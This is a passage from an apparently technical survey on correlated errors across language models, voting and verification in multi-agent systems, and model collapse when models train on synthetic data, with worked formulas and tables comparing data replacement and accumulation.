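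Even quite different models can make the same mistake if they read the same faulty document. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the effect for nine voters who answer yes or no and are normally wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. Adding a 10% chance that the voters share faulty evidence, which makes each wrong 80% of the time, raises this to 11.57%.

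If only some of the votes can be checked, whether to start with the closest ones depends on how often the faulty evidence misleads each voter. In this example, a verifier that errs 2% of the time lowers the error to 7.93% by checking the closest 26% of votes, compared with 9.06% if it checks the same number at random. If the faulty evidence instead misleads each voter 90% of the time, shared failures often produce unanimous votes, and 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. With about the same number of checks, the error is then 9.98% when the verifier starts with the close votes, 9.41% when it chooses at random, and 6.73% when it starts with the unanimous votes.

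The verifier also needs its own evidence. In the first version of the example, if the faulty evidence always misleads the verifier too, checking every vote gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than with no checks. Krishnamaneni chose these rates for illustration, so a builder would have to measure the real ones before deciding which votes to check.

Tests of real models suggest that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. On a second set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came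 from different companies, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make a vote less diverse.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, the best models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, which estimates from other models how often two wrong answers to the same question match and measures how far a given pair of models exceeds that rate.

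In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the group as a whole knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because on questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

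Forecasts have similar problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect correlation. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation would arise among any competent forecasters, because an unforeseeable event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

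### What a correctness signal adds

In October 2026, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved how much repeated sampling can achieve by itself. They considered a chain of n steps in which a program may ask the model as often as it likes at each step, but must commit to one answer before moving on. Nothing tells the program whether an answer was right, and a wrong choice leaves no trace in later steps. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong answer, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the chain fails. For the hardest tasks of this kind, the number of calls must grow in proportion to

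(n/γ²) × log(n/δ).

Voting achieves this rate when each step has only a few possible wrong answers, so a better way of combining the samples could save at most a constant factor. The logarithm grows slowly, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi calculation. The gap can matter much more, because halving it quadruples the number of calls. If a wrong answer is as likely as the right one, no number of samples is enough.

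With a perfect check before each commitment, the number of calls per step no longer grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The program calls the model until an answer passes, which takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average if the model errs with probability ε. For a million steps at 99% accuracy, that is about 1.01 calls and 1.01 checks per step, compared with 4.1 votes. A perfect check also works when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting will usually select the wrong answer, but a perfect check finds the right one after 2.5 attempts on average.

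Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for imperfect checks. With c again as the share of errors caught and f as the false-alarm rate, an accepted answer is wrong with probability

ε(1 − c) / (ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)).

This is lower than ε whenever c is greater than f, so the check only has to reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. That condition is much easier to meet than Dastidar's. The check that lowered ten-step success from 60% to 37% would raise it to 72% if the program threw away each rejected answer and asked again. The better check would raise it to 89%, compared with 66% for repair. A false alarm does little harm because a fresh attempt is right 95% of the time in this example.

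The calculation assumes that a new attempt is independent of the rejected one. If the model makes the same mistake every time, asking again doesn't help. This may be why Bhattacharjee and colleagues recovered more training samples by telling the generator what had gone wrong. Asking again also requires that the program can undo the step.

Zhao and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model erred on 4.9% of steps. At that rate, 45% of unchecked chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. In another test, a program checked the result after every four steps and returned to the last correct result if it found an error. With these checks, 99 out of 100 chains succeeded, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16.

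Checking more often uses more compute on checks, while checking less often means repeating more work after an error. When errors are rare, the interval between checks that minimizes total compute is close to the square root of c_v/ε, where c_v is the compute needed for one check, measured in model calls, and ε is the error rate. This formula assumes a constant error rate, but in the experiments the rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

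### Comparing teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared whole systems with and without checks between agents. It tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of six sets of tasks and one of five ways to organise the work. In the simplest design, a single agent worked alone. In an independent team, several agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating model assigned the work and checked the results. The other two designs let agents debate, either with or without a coordinator. Every design had the same total reasoning budget.

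Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and centralised teams 4.4 times. The researchers used the tokens in the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures had caused, so the first figure does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. Even as an estimate of extra work, it is hard to interpret, because the researchers' own classification of errors puts coordination failures at zero in independent teams, whose agents never coordinated.

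Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed about equally often. Teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, so checking did catch mistakes. But these teams also used much of their fixed budget on messages, which left less for the task. The independent teams did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

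The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the ones before it, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams scored 70% lower. Adding agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

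The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the properties of the language model, the task and the team. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success. A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own. But the statistical model identified the best design for 87% of the configurations left out, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how well a given design will perform.

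## What happens to a model trained on another model's output

In training loops, errors can build up over many generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse and distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and are often much less varied.

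### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues consider finite samples the main cause. A new model sees only a limited number of the previous model's outputs, which may omit rare cases by chance. This error would disappear only with an infinitely large sample.

A model may also be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of a group of toddlers and adults peaks at a height that hardly anyone in the group has. Fitting a second bell curve to the output of the first doesn't make this mistake worse, because one bell curve can describe the output of another perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data and perfect training, this kind of error arises only in the first generation.

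The third source of error is imperfect training. The procedure that adjusts a model's parameters may favour some solutions over others, so even a capable model with unlimited data can end up slightly wrong. The three errors also interact. A more capable model can describe the data more accurately, but it can also reproduce more of the chance patterns in a small sample.

### How a rare word disappears

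The effect of finite samples is easiest to see in a "model" that is only a list of words and their frequencies. Suppose that a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that each dataset contains 1,000 words. The word is missing from a dataset with probability

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a word is missing from the output used for training, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never produces it, so no later model can learn it. If the word appears twice when it was expected once, its probability doubles in the next model.

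Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, points out that a word's expected frequency stays the same from round to round. The process isn't biased against rare words, but a word that disappears can't come back. After ten rounds, about 84% of words that started at 1 in 1,000 have disappeared, and the survivors appear about six times each on average. Geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how a gene variant can vanish from a small population by chance.

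These errors are random, so voting would reduce them. But voting combines several samples from the same source, whereas each model in the loop learns from a single sample and learns that sample's errors along with its real patterns. The next sample then adds new errors.

If the loop runs long enough, only one word remains. A word that made up 5% of the original text has a 5% chance of being that word. Getting down to one word can take a very long time, however. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By the paper's formula, a word that occurred once is more likely than not to be gone after two rounds. A word that occurred 10 times reaches that point after about 27 rounds, and one that occurred 100 times after about 286. Common words are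 therefore safe for any realistic number of rounds, but a name that appears once can disappear in the first round.

Real language models rarely give any word a probability of exactly zero, so a lost word could in principle return. Riis argues that such models lose distinctive phrases first. When a long context no longer appears in the data, a simple model falls back on shorter ones, and its prose stays fluent but becomes more generic.

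### The Gaussian theorem

Images have no fixed vocabulary from which an item can go missing. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains that researchers usually model them with Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. A mean and a variance (the spread) completely describe a one-dimensional bell curve. A program estimates both from n data points, draws n new points from the resulting curve, and repeats the process with the new points. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit.

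Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the variance still shrinks over many rounds because the product of such factors tends to fall. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 75% of the starting value. With n data points per round, the typical variance after t rounds is about e^(−t/n) times the original. It halves about every 70 rounds with 100 points per round, and about every 700,000 rounds with a million.

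Meanwhile, the mean "wanders off" in the theorem because each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. If σ² is the original variance, these differences raise the average squared distance from the true mean by σ²/n per round, so it reaches tσ²/n after t rounds.

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, showed that this is true only of the average over many runs. In any single run, the mean moves in smaller and smaller steps as the spread shrinks, and it finally settles at a wrong value. The average keeps growing because in a few runs the spread first increases and carries the mean a long way. For large samples, the mean settles within about 0.8 standard deviations of the true value in half of all runs. (The standard deviation is the square root of the original variance.)

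A simulation in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows how the average error across runs can mislead. Xu and colleagues fixed the mean, estimated only the variance from 100 points per round, and ran the simulation 10,000 times. After 500 rounds, the variance had fallen to 5% of its original value or less in over 70% of the runs. In the most extreme run, it had grown more than 10,000-fold, and that run alone accounted for most of the average squared error. They argue that the typical run matters more than the average because a developer trains one series of models, not thousands.

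### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model that Meta released in 2022. It has 125 million parameters, about one-thirtieth as many as the smallest models in the arithmetic test by Sinha and colleagues. Training new models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned this one, meaning they trained an already trained model further.

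The researchers first fine-tuned OPT-125m on wikitext2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Then they divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size. The researchers fine-tuned the original OPT-125m on this dataset, used the resulting model to generate the next dataset, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

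When the researchers kept none of the original data, they reported a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose from 34 for the first model to between 54 and 62. The later models were clearly worse than the first, but still much better than OPT-125m without fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training data, the loss was minor.

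The paper illustrates the decline with a prompt about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about Revival architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Across the whole dataset, later models wrote more passages that were highly likely under the first model, but also some that it would almost never have written. To test whether repetition was the cause, the researchers penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original, so repetition was not the cause.

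No filter removed bad continuations at any stage, so the list of languages could go into the next training set. The experiment is therefore evidence only for the weak claim that quality declines when nobody checks the outputs.

The use of beam search to generate the continuations may also have contributed. It kept only the five most probable continuations at each step, which favours common text even if the model has learned the rare cases perfectly. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment without beam search or human prompts, sampling each token from OPT-125m's own probabilities. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations.

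Le also counted rare words, defined as those outside the 1,000 most frequent. After ten generations with OPT-125m, the training text contained 59% as many different rare words as at the start. The lost-word calculation had predicted only 33%. For much simpler models, which predict a word mainly from the two before it, the same calculation was accurate to within three percentage points in every generation. Chance therefore explained almost all the word loss in the simple models, but some other factor helped preserve rare words in OPT-125m.

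Le's explanation is that every generation started again from the original OPT-125m, which had learned many rare words before the loop began and could reintroduce them. In another test, on abstracts of research papers, Le compared models that restarted this way with models that each continued from their predecessor's parameters. Both received 30% new human text in every generation. On rare words, the models that continued fell about 1.7 times as far behind a model trained only on human text as the models that restarted, and the gap was still growing. The original OPT-125m therefore gave the first experiment a source of outside information, which the pessimistic argument assumes is absent. If each model had continued from its predecessor, the loop might have lost rare words faster.

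### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some used several. The definitions fall into three groups according to what they measure:

| What the definition measures | Collapse has occurred if |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | error rises rapidly and catastrophically |
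| Error on real data | error is at all higher than with real data alone |
| Error on real data | error grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the model's output | variety shrinks towards zero |
| Shape of the model's output | distinct groups in the real data vanish or blur together |
| Shape of the model's output | rare cases disappear |
| Shape of the model's output | the model produces things with no counterpart in the real data |
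| Value of additional data | more data no longer reduces error at the rate expected from real data |

The first definition is closest to popular usage, but papers that use it often don't specify what counts as catastrophic. A later version of the paper, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, still counts eight definitions, and researchers continue to add others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, requires the error to be significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data.

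Schaeffer and colleagues use the work of Shumailov and colleagues to show how much depends on the choice. In the one-dimensional Gaussian case, the squared distance between the fitted curve and the original is

(error in the mean)² + (error in the standard deviation)².

Under the theorem, this distance grows without limit on average, and the variety vanishes. The average distance diverges because the mean drifts. The second term can't grow any further once the spread has shrunk to zero, because it then equals the original variance. (Schaeffer and colleagues give its limit as zero, but their argument needs only that it stays finite.) A remedy that preserved variety would therefore not necessarily stop the divergence. Ott showed that in a single run the mean settles too, so the variety collapses but the distance does not grow without limit.

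Schaeffer and colleagues read the curves for the language-model experiment in a 2023 version of the paper as showing that perplexity first rose, then fell somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This is collapse if any increase counts, but not if error must grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues called it collapse partly by a third definition, because later models wrote passages that the first model would never have produced.

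Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude that the results do not amount to collapse in the sense of losing rare cases. That conclusion is less secure, because average perplexity depends mostly on common words and can hide what happens to rare ones. When Le repeated the experiment and counted rare words directly, 41% of them had disappeared from the training text.

The 2023 version defined late collapse as a blurring together of distinct groups. The 2024 version referred to reduced variance instead, which fits the Gaussian theorem much better. Schaeffer separately objects that the experiments discard all or most of the earlier data in each round and keep the dataset the same size, which is not how developers usually work.

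### What makes collapse faster or slower

Theorists no longer think training on model outputs is enough by itself to cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three other conditions that matter: the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains, and how the size of the training sample changes.

Sample size matters even when no real data enters after the first round. Ott proved that the variance of the bell curve shrinks to zero only if the number of samples grows in proportion to the round number or more slowly. If it grows faster, some spread can survive indefinitely. Xu and colleagues calculated the effect on the mean when the variance is known. If every round uses the same number of samples, the expected squared error grows without limit. If round t uses t² times as many samples as the first model had, the loop still adds no knowledge,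 but the error never exceeds about 2.6 times that of the first model because the later copies are almost exact.

Larger samples are less effective against systematic error than against random error. Xu and colleagues gave an example in which every estimate of the mean is biased in the same direction, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. To prevent collapse in that case, the sample size at round n has to grow faster than n², compared with only a little faster than n for unbiased estimates. Beam search is a practical example of a method that introduces bias in the same direction in every round.

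Diffusion models produce images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in a loop of such models and shows that truncation, or cutting the process short, is enough by itself to move the output progressively away from the real data. In the toddlers-and-adults example, by contrast, the flaw distorted the output only once, and further copying made it no worse.

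Collapse can also be faster than it is for bell curves. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions for which the first model is very accurate, but the second can fail badly even when trained on all the original data plus an equal amount of synthetic data. The probability of failure doesn't shrink as the sample grows. These families are chosen to suit each sample size, so they show that such failures are possible, but not that they are usual for language models.

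Some properties improve before they decline. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own outputs for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Without a filter, the compositionality of the models' language (how regularly the meaning of a whole follows from its parts) rose and then fell. The same happened when the starting text was already as regular as possible, so the early rise was not just the removal of noise. A developer who measured only compositionality after a few generations could mistake the start of a decline for progress.

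Even a perfect copy can become wrong if the world changes. Le created 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. In each later generation, 30% of the text was new and correct, and the previous model generated the rest. When nobody moved, models that continued from their predecessors' parameters named the right city for 65% of the people, compared with 19% for models that restarted from the original OPT-125m. When 40% of the people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 28% for the continued models and 12% for the restarted ones. The inherited parameters had preserved outdated cities as well as correct ones, and the continued models named an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the restarted models and at most 3% for models trained only on new text.

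## Replacing real data, or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues threw away most or all of the original text before they trained each new model. A developer could instead keep the old data and add to them, or collect new human data for every round. Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 texts by people, and each model then writes 1,000 more. The tenth model's training data depend on the rule the developer follows:

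| Rule | Training data for the tenth model |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 texts by the ninth model |
| Accumulation | the 1,000 human texts and 9,000 texts by the nine earlier models |
| Fixed budget | 1,000 texts drawn at random from those 10,000, about 100 of them human |
| Fresh data | for example, 900 texts by the ninth model and 100 that people have just written |

Studies use different names for these rules. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), for example, calls replacement a "full synthetic" data cycle.

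### Why accumulation limits the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement with accumulation in linear regression, which predicts a number (such as the price of a house) by giving a weight to each of d measured quantities (such as its size and age). The first model estimates the weights from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then predicts answers for the same inputs, a program adds new noise with the same variance, and the next model learns from these noisy answers.

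Under replacement, each model inherits the errors of the last one and adds an equally large error of its own. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After n rounds the expected squared error is

n × σ²d/(T − d − 1),

a formula that Elvis Dohmatob and two colleagues had already proved. Under accumulation, the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the dataset, so their noise moves the weights only 1/i as far. Squaring this gives

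(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected error is at most 64% higher than the first model's, however long the loop runs.

The tenth model has ten times as much data under accumulation as under replacement, which might seem to explain the difference. To check this, the researchers also considered a dataset that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's outputs. The error then grows with the logarithm of n. The table gives all errors as multiples of the first model's error, and the last column shows what would happen if all the added data were real:

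| Round | Replacement | Growing, all from the latest model | Accumulation | Growing, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

With 10 measured quantities, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 under replacement and 0.16 under accumulation. A hundred rounds of real data would have reduced it to 0.001. Accumulation therefore keeps the error from growing large, but it doesn't make the synthetic data useful.

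Dey and Donoho extended this analysis to a wider family of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues did the same for bell curves in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024). With 100 data points per round, the expected variance under accumulation settles at 98.4% of its original value, while replacement halves the typical variance about every 70 rounds.

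These proofs concern random error, and accumulation is less effective against systematic error. Suppose every model's output is shifted from what the model learned by the same amount b, in the same direction. Under replacement, the tenth model is off by 9b and the hundredth by 99b. Under accumulation, they are off by about 1.9b and 4.2b, so the error grows much more slowly, but it never stops growing. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar slow rise in a simple method that blurs every data point a little in each round. The rise disappeared when they chose the amount of blur more carefully.

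### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round, a new model was trained from scratch and then generated a dataset as large as the original. Error on the original kind of story rose over the rounds when each new dataset replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new dataset was added to it. When the data accumulated without the original stories, the models still got worse, but more slowly, as the regression result predicts.

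The error of a model that generates the shapes of molecules also stayed steady for eight rounds when synthetic data was added to the real data. When synthetic data replaced the real data, most of the damage came in the first round of training on it.

For photographs of faces, however, accumulating data only slowed the rise in error. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or other accessories. A bound on average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep generating rare details.

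Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Again, the models got worse when AI-generated data replaced the real data, but not when it was added to the real data.

A developer who accumulates data needs more computing power for every new model. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested training each model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, in five settings ranging from bell curves to language models. The error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. In a calculation for the mean of a bell curve with large samples, the squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's, compared with 1.64 times under full accumulation, because each model trains on only a small selection of the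 data and adds its own sampling error.

### Two readings of the same plateau

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues tested loops in which image models train on images generated by earlier models. One loop used only generated images, a second added them to a fixed set of real photographs, and a third brought in new photographs every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the loop with new photographs avoided a decline.

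The disagreement is about the loop that kept a fixed set of photographs. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a run in which a standard measure of the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error did not keep growing.

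Nobody disputes the curve. For a developer choosing training images today, the doubling is a good reason to leave out the generated ones. The plateau matters more to someone who fears that image models will eventually become useless. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper by Alemohammad and others, calls the decline "mitigated" if quality levels off below that of the first model, and prevented if there is no loss. It lists new real data and a verifier among the methods that have prevented a decline, and both bring outside information into the training loop.

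### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, kept the synthetic share of the data constant and asked what happens as the whole dataset grows. In linear regression with n examples, a share p of them synthetic, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c².

Here c² is the error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data and no real data. A model trained on a mixture learns a weighted average of the true rule and the synthetic one. If the synthetic rule is off by c, the average is off by pc, which gives a squared error of p²c². Adding more data in the same mixture shrinks only the first term, so the error can't fall below p²c².

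Suppose again that d is 10 and the noise variance is 1, and let c² be 0.1, the error of the first model in the earlier example. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the lowest possible error is 0.001. The two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, so more data can at most halve the error from there. If 1% are synthetic, the lowest possible error is 0.00001, and the two terms become equal only at a million examples.

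The abstract gives 1% as an example of a synthetic share that can cause collapse, and Ott gives 0.1% when describing the same work. Neither figure is a threshold, because in the formula any constant share eventually stops progress. "Collapse" here means that larger datasets no longer help. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also write that a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, but they define collapse as performance that degrades over time. The formula doesn't show degradation, so a model trained on data that is 1% synthetic may be excellent but stop improving as the dataset grows.

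This result is compatible with the bound of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Under accumulation, the error levels off at 1.64 times the first model's, whereas adding real datasets of the same size would have reduced it towards zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided because the error stops growing. Dohmatob and colleagues still call this collapse, since the error stops falling.

The formula for strong collapse also assumes that the synthetic examples all follow one wrong rule, so their error is systematic, and that this rule stays equally wrong however large the dataset grows. If better models wrote the later examples, c² would fall, and so would the limit. The formula also assumes that the real examples come from exactly the same source as the test questions and that nobody filters the synthetic ones.

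Dohmatob and colleagues also tested more realistic models. Small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits stopped improving with more data, unless the synthetic share was close to zero. Synthetic stories slowed the improvement of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but for language models this is still a prediction.

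### How much real data is enough

New real data in every round can prevent the plateau. If each model's error determines the quality of the next round's synthetic data, the new error equals σ²d/n plus p² times the old one. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it settles at σ²d/n divided by 1 − p², so larger datasets help again. The table gives this error as a multiple of the error from an equally large dataset of real examples, and compares it with training on the real part alone:

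| Real share in each round | Error with the synthetic data | Error with the real part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Any share of real data above zero keeps the error from growing without limit, but a very small share leaves a large error. Synthetic data can reduce the error here, by half at most, because they carry over what earlier models learned from earlier real data.

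That benefit depends on the real data being new each time. If half of each dataset is real but the real half is always the same, the error settles at 2.67, which is worse than the 2 from using the real half alone. This may explain why repeated mixing consistently did worse than real data alone in simulations by Dohmatob and colleagues, although their formula suggests that mixing should do better.

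When real data is scarce, adding a few synthetic examples may help even in a single round. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers. When they had 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the error. When they had more, adding synthetic examples almost always raised the error, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did.

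Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found much larger benefits. They pretrained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and they used only one round of synthetic data. Some of the synthetic data were web pages that another model had rewritten, either in clear prose or as questions and answers. The rest were textbook chapters that the model had written from only keywords or outlines taken from web pages.

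With a large dataset, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone did not give this speedup. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. Training on textbooks alone led to much higher error than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

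These results contradict the idea that any synthetic data must do harm. They don't refute the formula for strong collapse, because the experiment broke one of its assumptions. The ordinary web text was unfiltered, while the tests used Wikipedia and other varied collections, so the real data did not match the test either. Suppose that real and synthetic data both mislead the model, but in unrelated ways. With r² as the error from unlimited real data alone, the lowest possible error is then

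(1 − p)²r² + p²c²,

which is smallest when p = r²/(r² + c²). A synthetic share of 30% would be best if c² were about 2.3 times r². Rewritten pages also contain information from the original pages, which may be why they worked better than textbooks.

The best share of rewritten text may be smaller for larger models. At a fixed 50 billion tokens, as models grew, a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text became slightly worse than one with one-third. Pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model were better training data than those rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter model, but using a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement.

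### Which conditions resemble real pretraining

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results come from experiments that unrealistically discard existing data after training a model. They expect computing power and datasets to keep growing, data quality to keep improving, and synthetic text to accumulate beside human text while the human share falls. Under these conditions, they predict that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit.

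Complete replacement is a poor description of the web, but complete accumulation isn't accurate either. Websites close and publishers block the programs that collect text, so a new developer may not be able to collect everything that was available a few years earlier. Large AI companies are in a better position because they already have human text collected before most of the web's AI writing appeared.

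Later models don't train on everything either. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens of available text, so even Llama 3 used only around 1.5% of that amount. Real training therefore falls between accumulation and a fixed budget. Schaeffer and colleagues note that error appears to stabilise under a fixed budget, but that nobody has proved it. Developers also select their text instead of drawing it at random. A filter that favours fluent prose might raise the synthetic share, while one that detects machine-written text would lower it.

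Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, in a loop that only copies word frequencies, the expected number of rounds until complete collapse, when a single word remains, is proportional to the size of the dataset. With a quadrillion tokens, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But a large dataset protects only common words. If new data replaces the old, a name that occurs once can disappear in the first round. If new data is added to the old, the original mention remains, although it becomes an ever smaller part of the dataset.

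The researchers acknowledge this danger. They expect rare cases to disappear but don't know how many or how fast, and they know of no work connecting that loss to how data accumulate. Their argument also covers only pretraining. In later stages, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, suitable human examples may be scarce, and a loop could come closer to replacing real data.

### Models that learn from one another

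Text on the web comes from many models, so a new model may train on its competitors' outputs as well as its own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's outputs. A source that never changes, such as human data or a model its developer no longer retrains, counts as stable.

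In one example, a model retrains only on its own outputs and collapses. A second model learns from both the first and a stable source, and it also collapses. A third model, which learns only from stable sources, does not collapse, and neither does a fourth, which learns only from the third. To avoid collapse, a model therefore needs a connection to a stable source, either directly or through other models, and must not learn from any model that lacks one. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, but not large language models as developers train them.

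Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the small language model OPT-125m, fine-tuned each copy on its part, and had the copies generate new text. They then shuffled the new text, divided it again and repeated the process for ten rounds. They did the same with GPT-2, which is also small.

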